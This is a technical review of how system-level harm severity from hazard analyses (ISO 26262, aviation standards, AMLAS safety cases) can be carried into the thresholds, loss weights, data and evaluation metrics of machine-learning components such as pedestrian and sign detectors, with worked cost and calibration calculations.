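# Using System-Level Harm Severity to Train Machine Learning Components

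## What a hazard analysis produces and how a component is trained

A hazard analysis is a systematic study of how a system could cause harm, how badly, and in which situations. Engineers analyse cars, trains, medical devices and industrial plant this way, ideally before they settle the design, to decide which parts need the most care. Many of these systems now include a component that learned its behaviour from examples, such as a camera-based pedestrian detector, a model that ranks emergency patients by urgency, or a classifier that flags posts on a social platform. People or other parts of the system act on the component's output, so its errors can hurt someone.

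By default, the hazard analysis does not affect how the component learns. The analysis distinguishes fatal failures from merely annoying ones, but standard training weights every example equally. Severity is how bad the harm is if a hazardous event happens. Several methods carry it from the analysis into the component, and they differ mainly in where they put it.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

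ISO 26262, the international standard on failures of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, has one of the most explicit rating schemes. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, describes the analysis in three steps. Engineers list the malfunctions that could lead to a hazard, place each one in the driving situations where it might occur, and rate each combination of hazard and situation, called a "hazardous event". The situation matters a great deal. Becker, Nasser and Brewer (2020) note in *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications* that unwanted acceleration may do less harm on an open, straight road than at an intersection full of pedestrians.

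Each hazardous event gets three ratings.

| Rating | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity (S) | no injuries | light or moderate injuries | severe injuries, survival probable | life-threatening or fatal injuries | – |
| Exposure (E) | incredible | very low probability | low probability | medium probability | high probability |
| Controllability (C) | controllable in general | simply controllable | normally controllable | difficult or impossible to control | – |

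Exposure measures how likely the vehicle is to be in a given situation, such as on a wet motorway, not how likely the fault is. Controllability measures whether the driver or anyone else involved can still avert the harm. For severity, the standard offers a rough numerical guide, which the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reproduces in its 2018 analysis of automated lane centring. An event is rated S3 if the probability of an injury of grade 5 or 6 on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, a medical scale from 0 to 6, exceeds 10%. It is rated at least S2 if the probability of an injury of grade 3 or above exceeds 10%.

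A lookup table converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, which runs from A (least stringent) to D. Schildbach's shortcut is to add the three numbers. A sum of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Any lower sum, or any rating of zero, means QM, or "quality management", for which ordinary engineering practice is enough. In one of NHTSA's worked examples, a lane-centring system steers too little at high speed on a divided highway while the driver is not paying attention, and the car leaves the road and hits a rigid obstacle. The ratings are S3, E4 and C3, which add up to 10, so the hazard is rated ASIL D.

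The level then determines how much rigour the developers must apply, for example through redundant parts or independent monitors. Each hazard also yields a safety goal, a top-level requirement such as preventing excessive acceleration under all operating conditions. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assembled 3,000 cases from real automotive projects. Each case records the hazardous event, the people at risk, the three ratings, the resulting ASIL, a safety goal and the time available before a fault turns dangerous. The ASIL follows mechanically from the ratings, but the ratings are expert judgements. Two safety engineers independently reviewed the cases and agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior colleague settled the rest.

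An integrity level is a poor stand-in for severity when training a component. NHTSA warns that a hazard with the top severity rating can end up at ASIL A or QM because the situation is rare or the driver can easily cope. In the same analysis, too little steering is rated ASIL B when the system keeps the driver engaged and ASIL D when it does not. The crash is equally severe in both cases, but an engaged driver is better able to prevent it.

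QM parts can contribute to injuries too. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers performance shortfalls, such as a detector missing a pedestrian in heavy rain even though all its hardware is working. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) analyze a hands-off driving feature whose unintended activation was rated only QM. If the perception software wrongly classifies the road as suitable, drivers may take their hands off the wheel when they still need to steer, and the ISO 21448 analysis rated the severity of that hazard S2.

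The other difficulty is that the ratings are ordered grades. S3 is worse than S2, but the scheme doesn't define how many S2 events equal one S3 event, or how much needless braking is acceptable to avoid one collision. Someone has to decide, and automatic braking shows how awkward that can be. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents the safety case for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in simulation. Its analysts gave a missed pedestrian very high severity but also high controllability, since the driver can still brake. They gave "ghost braking", where the car brakes for something that is not a pedestrian, high severity, since it can be fatal, and very low controllability, since the driver cannot counteract it.

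The gap between the ratings for excessive and insufficient braking is wider on buses. Across the systems that Becker and colleagues studied, excessive braking rated as high as C and insufficient braking no higher than B, largely because a trained driver can brake when the automation fails to. Excessive braking also endangers the people on board. Early research that they cite found that unsupported standing passengers facing forward lost their balance at an average deceleration of 0.13 g.

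Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA ended that investigation, citing "low demonstrated hazard". This suggests that the typical harm from needless braking can be much less than its worst-case rating, although one closed investigation does not show that such braking is harmless.

### How a classifier learns

Take a detector that looks at a camera image and estimates the probability p that a person is in the vehicle's path. Its developers start with a large set of images that people have labelled, with y = 1 where someone is in the path and y = 0 where nobody is. For each image they compute a loss, a number that grows as the estimate departs from the label. The usual choice is cross-entropy:

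loss = −log p if a person is there, and −log(1 − p) if nobody is.

With natural logarithms, giving a probability of 0.9 to a person who is really there costs 0.11. Giving that person 0.1 costs 2.30, and 0.01 costs 4.61, so confident mistakes are expensive. Training then adjusts the model's internal parameters in many small steps to reduce the average loss over all N examples:

average loss = (1/N) × (loss₁ + loss₂ + … + loss_N).

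A standard classifier computes a raw score and converts it into p. During training, each example pushes that score in proportion to y − p. If the classifier gives a person 0.1, training pushes the score up with a strength of 0.9. If it gives an empty road 0.9, training pushes the score down equally hard. Cross-entropy therefore treats the two mistakes the same, although missing the person may lead to a death and the false detection may lead to a jolt.

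Cross-entropy is also a proper loss, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the model outputs the true probability. Suppose the detector cannot tell ten images apart, and three of them contain a person. Outputting 0.3, the true fraction, for all ten gives an average loss of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for an output of 0.5 and 0.64 for 0.2.

Every training example counts equally because the average loss over the training images is meant to estimate the detector's average loss in use. If the images are a fair sample of what the detector will meet on the road, counting each one once gives a fair estimate. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, compare this with the approach of safety engineers, who commonly treat risk as exposure multiplied by severity. Training already reflects exposure, because common situations supply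 more images than rare ones, but developers have to add severity deliberately.

An ASIL would therefore make a bad training weight even if its letters were numbers. It includes exposure, which the training data already reflect, so weighting by it would count exposure twice. This assumes that the data are a fair sample, but Abrecht and colleagues stress that real data sets cover rare events badly. A rare event with grave consequences can matter as much for safety as a common one with mild consequences, yet the training data may contain hardly any examples of it.

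### From probabilities to braking

The system brakes when the detector's probability exceeds a decision threshold. Suppose the developers test the detector on 1,000 separate scenes, 50 of which have a person in the path, and set the threshold at 0.5. The probability exceeds 0.5 in 40 of those 50 scenes, so the detector's sensitivity, the share of real cases it catches, is 80%. The other 10 are misses. The probability also exceeds 0.5 in 19 of the 950 scenes with no one in the path, a false-alarm rate of 2%. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 cuts the misses to 2 and raises the false alarms to 57. Changing the threshold moves the same model to a different operating point, meaning a different pair of miss rate and false-alarm rate.

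Two other properties of the model don't depend on the choice of threshold. The first is ranking quality, the model's ability to give higher scores to scenes with a person than to scenes without one. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen scene with a person scores higher than a randomly chosen empty one. A detector with an AUROC of 0.97 orders 97% of such pairs correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing.

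Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so it can only be assessed over many forecasts. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, illustrate it with 123 rain forecasts published in 1920. On 15 occasions the forecaster gave a chance of rain between 40% and 49%, and it rained on 8 of them, or 53%, so those forecasts were slightly too low.

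A model can have either property without the other. A detector that outputs 0.05 for all 1,000 scenes is perfectly calibrated overall, since 5% of them contain a person, but it is useless for deciding when to brake. Halving all of a good detector's output probabilities would leave its AUROC unchanged but make it poorly calibrated.

Now suppose that the people responsible for the car judge a miss to be 9 times as bad as needless braking. This cost ratio of 9 was chosen for easy arithmetic, not taken from a hazard analysis. It gives the following cost matrix.

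| | Person in path | Nobody in path |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0 | 1 |
| Do not brake | 9 | 0 |

The threshold of 0.1 has a lower total cost than 0.5, even though it produces more errors. At 0.5 the detector makes 29 errors, and its 10 misses and 19 false alarms cost 10 × 9 + 19 = 109. At 0.1 it makes 59 errors, but its 2 misses and 57 false alarms cost only 2 × 9 + 57 = 75. If the probabilities are calibrated, 0.1 is the break-even point, because at that probability not braking has an expected cost of 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and braking has an expected cost of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

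The matrix is simplified in that it assigns a penalty of 9 to every miss, whether the car is moving slowly through a car park or travelling at 80 km/h. A hazard analysis would rate those two events quite differently. Severity can therefore vary between classes of error, as it does in this matrix, or from one example to the next.

### Four places for severity

Developers can build the cost ratio of 9 into the decision threshold. They train the detector in the ordinary way, leave its probabilities unchanged, and have the car brake at 0.1. This approach, ex post weighting, applies the costs only to the finished model's output. If the cost ratio changes, developers can change the threshold without retraining the detector. However, the approach depends heavily on calibration. Silva Filho and colleagues note that with a poorly calibrated model, developers have to search for the best threshold again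 whenever the costs change.

Developers can instead put severity into the loss. A class weight could multiply the loss of every scene with a person by 9. If the model gives a person a probability of 0.1, the gradient that pushes the score up then grows from 0.9 to 8.1. A severity weight can also vary within a class, so that a pedestrian in front of a fast car counts more than one in front of a slow car. Both kinds of weight change the trained model, including the probabilities it outputs.

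A third way to bring severity into training is through the data. Showing the detector each scene with a person nine times as often has the same effect on the total loss as giving that scene a weight of 9. Abrecht and colleagues describe this kind of over- and undersampling as creating an "adjusted exposure". Collecting new images of people crossing fast roads at night differs from both because it adds information that the old images lacked.

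Finally, developers can include severity in the metric they use to decide whether a model is good enough to use. A risk-aware metric weights each error by its likely consequences, as the totals of 109 and 75 did above. It doesn't change how any one model is trained, but it affects which candidate the developers keep.

A team that combines these methods can easily count severity twice. If it trains with a class weight of 9 and also sets the threshold at 0.1, its car will brake far more often than the stated severities justify. But a small model that cannot learn everything may need training that emphasizes the most serious mistakes, because no later threshold can recover a distinction it never learned. The question for the evidence is therefore whether to account for severity in the threshold, the loss, the data or the metric.

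## Standards and case studies on turning severity into training requirements

Safety engineers based decisions on severity long before they worked with machine learning components. In established practice, developers must work more rigorously and accept a lower failure rate when a hazard is more severe. Neither requirement specifies how heavily to weight one mistake relative to another in training, and the worked safety cases discussed below don't give that weight either.

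### Severity as a ceiling on failures

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes two ways civil aviation uses severity. A function whose failure would do more harm gets a higher development assurance level, which requires more rigorous development work. It also gets a lower ceiling on the average probability of that failure, called a quantitative safety objective. For a "minor" failure, such as one that slightly increases the crew's workload, the ceiling is 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. Conventional practice applies these ceilings only to hardware. Software gets an assurance level but no failure rate, because the guidelines are designed for finding and correcting development errors. Automotive integrity levels likewise don't prescribe a loss function.

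A learned component doesn't fit this division well, because it is software with a measurable error rate. Pai expects aviation rules to require failure ceilings for such components too, and calculates one for a neural network. The example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft nears a restricted area marked by No Entry signs. Its analysts rated a missing alert as minor because pilots remain the main safeguard. A fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could cause the hazard, divides the overall ceiling among the parts. The sign detector's share allows it to miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations.

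The rest is probability. The detector examines 12 images during the approach, and the system confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least 6 of them. Overlooking the sign therefore takes at least 7 missed images. If the detector misses each image with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(sign overlooked) = the sum, for i = 7 to 12, of C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result reaches 2 in 10,000 at p ≈ 0.124. Pai chooses 0.1, which leaves a margin, so the training team has to deliver a recall (another name for sensitivity) of at least 0.9 on test images. A related calculation gives the size of the test set, about 26,400 independent images.

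Independence is a strong assumption for consecutive pictures of the same sign. If fog or glare made the detector miss either all 12 images or none, a 10% miss rate per image would become a 10% miss rate per sign, 500 times the ceiling.

Severity affects this calculation only by setting the ceiling. The team can reach a recall of 0.9 with an ordinary loss, a weighted loss, better images or a lower threshold.

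These conversions also depend on where the system operates. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, consider a pedestrian detector that fails once in 1,000 obstacles. In a city, where it might meet an obstacle every minute, it would fail 0.06 times per hour. In the countryside, with one obstacle an hour, it would fail 0.001 times per hour. Safety engineers care about this hourly rate, which differs 60-fold for the same model.

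### Proposals to put harm into the loss

Delseny and colleagues, a working group with members from Airbus, Renault, Thales and other manufacturers, also object that the usual loss functions ignore the safety effects of a mistake. The group classes a missed pedestrian as catastrophic and a false detection, which could cause needless abrupt braking, as only "major". It discusses building a measure of harm into the loss, but notes that this idea defines risk differently from aviation standards, which define it by severity and probability. It lists the design of safety-aware losses as an open challenge.

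*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) counts an unwanted outcome as a harm if its cost to people exceeds some threshold. It defines safety as minimising both the risk of harms, which is their expected cost, and the epistemic uncertainty about them. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more knowledge could in principle remove, such as not knowing how a detector behaves in conditions missing from its training images.

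They criticise ordinary losses as abstract distances between predicted and true values. Such a loss has the form L(h(x), y), where h(x) is the model's prediction for input x and y is the true label. The harm an error causes people may also depend on the situation, which gives a loss of the form L(x, h(x), y). Missing a pedestrian on the pavement and missing one in the car's path are the same error under the first form, but can have very different losses under the second.

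A severity weight only partly meets this definition, because reweighting existing examples does not reduce epistemic uncertainty. Severity values are also hard to obtain. Decisions such as parole or lending have few possible outcomes, and the bad ones are often obvious. But for machines that act in the physical world, Varshney and Alemzadeh consider it nearly impossible to list every outcome, let alone ask people to rate the severity of each, so they suggest estimating severity from data.

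Automotive engineers have made more practical versions of the proposal. In *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020) list class weighting as one way to make a driving network safer. They point out that a balanced class distribution gives the best benchmark scores but not necessarily the safest network. Abrecht and colleagues suggest deriving the severity weight from an analysis of safety relevance.

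The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) comes closest to a recommendation. It proposes dividing a system's operating conditions into scenarios, with much lower error rates in those that can lead to graver harm. To achieve those rates, it suggests cost-sensitive learning, meaning training that takes into account how serious different errors are. It also calls for every learned component to report calibrated uncertainty. Cost-sensitive learning can conflict with calibration, because weighting errors changes the probabilities that a model learns to output. The relevant chapter does not explain how to reconcile the two.

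All these proposals give reasons for weighting. None works through a case in which a hazard analysis produces the weight.

### From missed stop signs to a training set

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for the British Standards Institution, is the closest thing to an official worked example. It applies ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification on artificial intelligence and safety in road vehicles, to a stop-sign detector. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses a very similar example to present AMLAS, a six-stage method for building a safety case around a learned component. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

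AMLAS first defines what the component must achieve, whatever technology it uses. For the stop-sign detector, safety engineers start with a tolerable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, which they might set by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They divide this by the number of signs the car is likely to meet in that distance to get a tolerable probability of missing any one sign. They then use the camera's frame rate, the number of detections the car needs before it acts, and its stopping distance to convert that probability into a requirement per frame. The component must detect a stop sign in the correct position in 95% of frames in which one is within 80 metres.

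False detections also matter, because a car that stops for no reason may cause a rear-end collision. In the AMLAS version, the probability of detecting a non-existent sign must stay below 1% per frame. At 30 frames a second, a detector that barely met this limit would report a false sign about every three seconds on average. The limit makes sense only if later parts of the system require repeated detections.

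The next stage turns these requirements into measurable ones. Both documents use mean average precision, or mAP, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are right, and how well its boxes fit the signs. The detector must score at least 0.90, including under specified variations in rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage to the sign. Because mAP summarises performance over many thresholds, two detectors with the same score can have different numbers of misses and false alarms at the threshold the car uses. Hawkins therefore asks developers to justify why the chosen score satisfies the original requirements.

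The third stage sets rules for the data. Images must resemble those from the car's camera, and labels must enclose the whole sign. The data must cover every viable combination of conditions and include an equal number of samples for each type of road sign. In the use case, the developers start with about 52,000 images of 43 sign classes from German roads. They remove signs that do not apply in the UK, merge rare wildlife warnings into a single class, discard surplus speed-limit images and add synthetic images because too few show heavy rain.

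Equal sample counts do not reflect severity, because a stop sign gets no more samples than a sign whose loss would matter much less. The rule also removes most of the information about how common each sign is on the road, so it affects any weight the team might add later.

AMLAS does not prescribe a loss function for training, but developers must record and justify their choices in a log. In Hawkins's example, the developers start from a network already trained for an autonomous truck and choose two general techniques for improving performance, neither of which involves severity. They then train many candidate models and discard those that fail the requirements.

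Developers first weigh one kind of error against the other when they choose among the remaining candidate models. Both documents call for a "Pareto optimal" model, meaning that no other candidate does better on misses without doing worse on false alarms, or the reverse. Several candidates can meet that description, so the developers must consider how a missed sign and a false one would each affect the vehicle. This is the closest either document comes to using a cost ratio, and neither gives the ratio a value. The last two stages test the chosen model on independently collected, deliberately difficult data and check that it still meets the requirements inside the complete system.

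In an earlier study, *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) require that a detector miss no pedestrian in more than one of five frames. They interpret this as a need to avoid misses, and derive from it a requirement that human labellers mark every pedestrian in the training images correctly, because a model trained on images with unlabelled people learns to miss people. They leave unnecessary stops out of the study, so they do not consider how many false alarms a miss is worth.

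Their attempt to apply the requirements also showed that the public data set they used had gaps that weighting the loss could not fix. Most of the pedestrians in it were much closer than the 50 metres at which the car has to decide whether to stop. It also contained no fog, no running pedestrians and no UK locations.

### A lane-keeping target traced to precision and recall

In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) try to link system-level safety more tightly to numerical requirements for the learned component. Their system keeps a car in its lane on a US highway at 31 metres per second, about 112 km/h. A learned component finds the lane markings, a tracker estimates the car's position between them, and a controller steers.

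The top-level requirement is that the car's probability of leaving its safe area stay below 1 in 100 million per hour. Given the lane width and vehicle size, this means the position error must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames. The perception system as a whole is allowed a 4.7 in a billion chance per hour of breaking that limit. The study then derives four requirements for the model: accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision (the share of detections that are right) above 0.995, and a limit on the average position error of correct detections.

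These figures allow far more misses than false detections. Given 1,000 real lane markings, a model just at the limits would miss 90 and report about 5 that do not exist. The architecture probably explains part of the difference. The tracker may extrapolate from earlier markings for up to 0.94 seconds when it has no current detection, whereas a false marking can shift the estimated lane at once. Because the tolerated counts depend on the tracker as well as on the harm each error could do, their ratio does not show how much worse one error is than the other.

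Near the end of the chain, the accuracy requirement also depends on judgement, not just on calculation from the hazard target. A model of how errors persist from frame to frame gives a maximum error rate of 2.7%, or an accuracy of at least 0.973. Shahbeigi and colleagues then relax the accuracy requirement to 0.889, citing validation results and other safeguards in the system, but they derive the recall and precision limits from the stricter figure. The relaxation may be reasonable, but it permits errors in 11.1% of cases, about four times the maximum rate from the model.

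The study also considers severity when comparing types of error. A false marking close to the car is more dangerous than one farther away. The study recommends that this "weighted hazard potential" guide the performance thresholds and the focus of validation, but does not suggest using it in the loss.

A training team could still use class weights to meet such limits. If a first model's recall were 0.88, the team might raise the weight on real markings until recall passed 0.910. That weight would reflect how much adjustment the model needed to pass the limit, not how severe a missed marking is.

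Hawkins is an author of all four of these York documents, so they illustrate one research group's approach better than industry practice. But Pai, working on aviation at NASA's Ames Research Center, also sets a performance limit without giving any instruction about the training loss.

### Turning grades into weights

A team that wants a severity weight must therefore construct it, and the grades in a hazard analysis provide little basis for one because they only rank severity. Suppose detector A misses 1 pedestrian in situations rated S3 and 15 in situations rated S1, while detector B misses 2 and 3. If an S1 miss counts 1 and an S3 miss counts 3, A scores 18 and B scores 9, where lower is better. If an S3 miss counts 100, A scores 115 and B scores 203. Both weightings respect the order of the grades, but the first favours B and the second favours A. The detectors tie when an S3 miss counts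 12 times as much as an S1 miss, and the team cannot tell from the grades whether the right ratio is above or below 12.

Even with agreed numbers, a team can misjudge exposure or the effect of the rest of the system. The table uses invented figures for missed pedestrians in two situations.

| | Town crossing by day | Rural road at night |
|---|---|---|
| Training images, per 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Harm if nothing corrects a miss | 10 | 30 |
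| Total weight using severity alone | 90 × 10 = 900 | 10 × 30 = 300 |
| Total weight using severity and exposure (9 to 1) | 900 × 9 = 8,100 | 300 × 1 = 300 |
| Camera misses that a second sensor corrects | 50% | 90% |
| Expected harm per camera miss | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 30 × 0.1 = 3 |

Assume that the images reflect how often each situation occurs. With severity weights alone, the night scenes make up 300 of the 1,200 units of total weight, or 25%. Multiplying by exposure as well counts exposure twice, as described earlier. This cuts the night scenes' share to 3.6%, so the more dangerous situation has very little influence on training.

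The correction depends on how the team collected its data. If it had applied the equal-samples rule from the stop-sign example to these situations, it would have 50 images of each. Severity weights alone would give totals of 500 and 1,500. Multiplying by exposure would change these to 4,500 and 1,500, restoring the 3-to-1 balance that severity weights produced with representative data. Including exposure in the weight can therefore be correct for equal samples, even though it double-counts exposure in representative data.

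The last two rows show the effect of a backup sensor. An uncorrected miss at night does three times as much harm as one at the town crossing, but the second sensor corrects most of the night misses, so a camera miss at the town crossing has the higher expected harm. The correct rate for this calculation is how often the second sensor succeeds when the camera has failed, which can be much lower than its overall success rate if the same fog or darkness impairs both sensors.

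Published analyses treat this dependence differently. Abrecht and colleagues assume a fixed system, because a new type of sensor or a different way of combining sensors would change how much each component matters. Pai notes that the sign detector belongs to a single chain in which any failure makes the whole function fail, so it is allowed fewer failures than it would be with redundant parts. The analysis covers only the function that warns the pilot, and a system that braked the aircraft automatically would need its own assessment.

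If engineers add a radar or transfer a task from the driver to the car, the harm caused by the model's errors may change even though the images and labels stay the same. If it does, a model trained with the old severity weights needs retraining. Engineers can account for such interactions by estimating expected harm in a simulation of the whole system, though this method has its own problems.

### Weights justified by argument

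Some teams simply write down weights and explain their reasons. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, does this for a protocol that selects images for safety audits. It defines "risk slices", which are groups of images that share a hazardous condition, and makes each slice's weight proportional to

severity × exposure × (1 / detectability) × overreliance.

Detectability is how easily the component should handle the condition, and overreliance is the danger that good average performance leads people to trust the component too much. For pedestrian detection, the slice weights are 0.23 for people partly hidden by vehicles, 0.19 for night, 0.15 for small or distant people, 0.11 for glare, 0.08 for crowds and 0.05 for motion blur. A frame's score is the sum of the weights of the slices it belongs to. Hüger describes the weights as a compact form of a safety argument and uses them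 to choose test images, not to train the detector.

Hüger tested the protocol on 1,000 driving images, and it selected the 200 with the highest scores. The detector missed at least one pedestrian in a risky condition in 98.5% of those, compared with 34.0% of 200 images chosen at random. This is a large gain in audit efficiency, but it is weak evidence that the individual weights are right. Of the 1,000 images, 634 belonged to no slice and could not count as successes, so random selection could reach only about 37% on average. The detector also missed 95.5% of the annotated pedestrians in the random sample. It seems to have failed on more than nine in ten of the images that belonged to any slice, so equal weights would probably have done nearly as well.

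The argument for the weights is also flawed. Hüger attributes the low weights for glare and blur to their rarity in the 1,000 images. Glare was rare, at 0.3%, but blur affected 10% of the images, far more than crowds (2.6%) or night (0.2%), which both received higher weights. Lowering a weight because a condition is rare in the data would also count exposure twice if a team reused these weights in a training loss.

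Sensitivity analysis, which recalculates a result under other plausible inputs, can show whether such problems matter. Hüger does not report one. A frame with a partly hidden pedestrian scores 0.23 and a blurred frame with a distant pedestrian scores 0.20, but raising the weight for blur from 0.05 to 0.10 reverses their order. An auditor could vary all six weights over ranges the engineers consider defensible, reselect the 200 images each time, and check whether the set of discovered failures changes much.

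The same approach works for detectors A and B. The team only needs to judge whether the ratio of S3 to S1 harm is above or below 12. If every value that the safety engineers would defend falls on one side, their disagreement about the exact number does not affect the choice of detector. If the values fall on both sides, the choice depends on a value judgement that someone responsible for the system has to make.

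Testing weights in a training loss takes more computation than testing them in an audit score or an evaluation metric. The team must retrain the model for each set of weights, and repeat each run several times, because random variation in training can also change which errors the model makes. For an audit score or evaluation metric, the team only has to recalculate the result from saved outputs.

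## Theory of thresholds, weighted losses and distorted probabilities

Once a team has agreed on a cost ratio, it can calculate the best decision threshold. If the model is flexible enough to learn the true probabilities, using the ratio as a training weight instead leads to identical decisions. However, the weighted model no longer outputs probabilities, and anyone who treats its outputs as probabilities will miscalculate the costs.

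### The threshold that minimises cost

A system should choose whichever decision has the lower expected cost. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, turns this rule into a threshold. Let q be the true probability that a person is in the car's path. The cost matrix has four entries: C_FN for a miss, C_FP for a false alarm, C_TP for braking when someone is there, and C_TN for driving on when nobody is. Then

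expected cost of braking = q × C_TP + (1 − q) × C_FP

expected cost of driving on = q × C_FN + (1 − q) × C_TN.

The two are equal when q reaches the threshold

t = (C_FP − C_TN) / (C_FP − C_TN + C_FN − C_TP),

and above it braking is cheaper. If correct decisions cost nothing, this simplifies to

t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

With the earlier costs of 9 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, t = 1/10 = 0.1.

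Only the ratio of the costs matters, so the team doesn't have to define a unit of cost. The formula also gives the cost ratio that a threshold implies. A system that acts whenever the true probability exceeds t treats a miss as (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm, so a threshold of 0.5 treats them as equally bad. Calibration errors change this implied ratio. If a detector outputs half the true probability, a threshold of 0.1 makes the car brake only when the true probability exceeds 0.2, which implies a cost ratio of 4 instead of 9. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, part of the documentation of the machine learning library scikit-learn, therefore says that developers can use the theoretical threshold without further tuning only if the model is calibrated and the data set is large and representative.

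The matrix is easy to fill in inconsistently. Elkan's example is a matrix published with a German credit data set, in which refusing a good customer costs 1 in lost profit, lending to a bad one costs 5 in lost principal, and the other two entries are 0. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so the two entries for refusal should be equal. The mistake distorts the totals but not the threshold, which is 1/6 either way because the formula uses only the difference between the two decisions under each true state. A bank that lends to one good and one bad customer and refuses one of each ends up 4 worse off, while one that lends to four good customers ends up 4 better off, a gap of 8. The matrix gives costs of 6 and 0, a gap of only 6.

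The braking matrix has a similar weakness. It assigns a cost of 0 to braking for a real person, although the passengers feel the same jolt as in a false alarm. If that jolt also has a cost of 1, the threshold becomes 1/(1 + 8), or 0.11. The change is small only because a miss has a much higher cost than a jolt.

If safety engineers disagree about the ratio but all place it between 5 and 20, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.17 down to 0.05. Their disagreement affects only scenes with probabilities in that range.

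A calibrated probability can support several decisions at once. Suppose the car can also slow down gently, which costs 0.2 if nobody is there and 3 if somebody is, since a slower collision does less harm. Comparing the expected costs of the three options gives two thresholds. The car should slow down when the probability that somebody is there exceeds 0.03 and brake hard when it exceeds 0.21.

### What a weighted loss teaches a model to output

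For inputs with true probability q, the expected cross-entropy of an output p is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

Its slope is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q. This is why cross-entropy is a proper loss. A class weight of w on the positive examples changes the expected loss to

−wq log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

and the lowest point moves to

p = wq / (wq + 1 − q).

Suppose the detector cannot tell 100 scenes apart, and 20 of them have a person in the path. With a weight of 9, those 20 count as 180, while the 80 empty scenes still count as 80. The output that minimizes the weighted loss is then 180/260, or about 0.69, although the true probability is 0.2. The table shows the effect of the same weight at other probabilities.

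| True probability q | Ideal output with w = 9 | Cheaper decision at a cost ratio of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | drive on |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | drive on |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | equal |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | brake |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | brake |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | brake |

A higher q always gives a higher output, and a q of 0.1 gives exactly 0.5, so comparing the weighted output with 0.5 leads to the same decision in every scene as comparing q with 0.1. The ranking of scenes, and therefore the AUROC, also stays the same. But 0.69 is no longer a probability. Someone who treated it as a probability would expect a person in 69 of those 100 scenes, when only 20 contain one.

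The pattern is simpler in terms of odds, the probability that something is the case divided by the probability that it is not. A weight of w multiplies the odds by w, so here odds of 0.25 become 2.25. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) prove in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* that this holds for a broad class of proper losses, including squared error and cross-entropy.

Resampling has the same effect on an ideal model. Elkan proves that multiplying the number of negative examples by t/(1 − t) makes a classifier with a built-in threshold of 0.5 act at a true probability of t. If t is 0.1, the factor is 1/9, so developers could keep one in nine of the empty scenes, chosen at random, or give each a weight of 1/9.

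Developers often add class weights because a class is rare, not because missing it is especially harmful. If 1% of chest X-rays show pneumonia, weighting each pneumonia image 99 times as heavily as each of the others gives both classes the same total weight. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same weight could express a judgement that a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The ideal output is the same in both cases. A team that balances the classes and then acts on outputs above 0.5 has in effect made that judgement, perhaps without discussing it.

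Developers sometimes need this kind of adjustment to get correct probabilities. Suppose a team trains a detector on equal numbers of images with and without a stop sign, but only one road image in ten contains a sign. The detector's outputs will be too high on the road. Applying the formula with w = 1/9 turns an output of 0.5 into 0.1. Elkan shows that this correction is exact if the images within each class are typical of the road and only the balance between the classes differs. The team could adjust the threshold instead. In an example from Silva Filho and colleagues, a model trained on balanced classes is used where positives outnumber negatives by 4 to 1, and the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

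### Recovering the probability

Developers who know the weight can reverse the distortion:

q = p / (p + w(1 − p)).

An output of 0.69 with a weight of 9 gives 0.69 / (0.69 + 9 × 0.31), which is 0.2 again.

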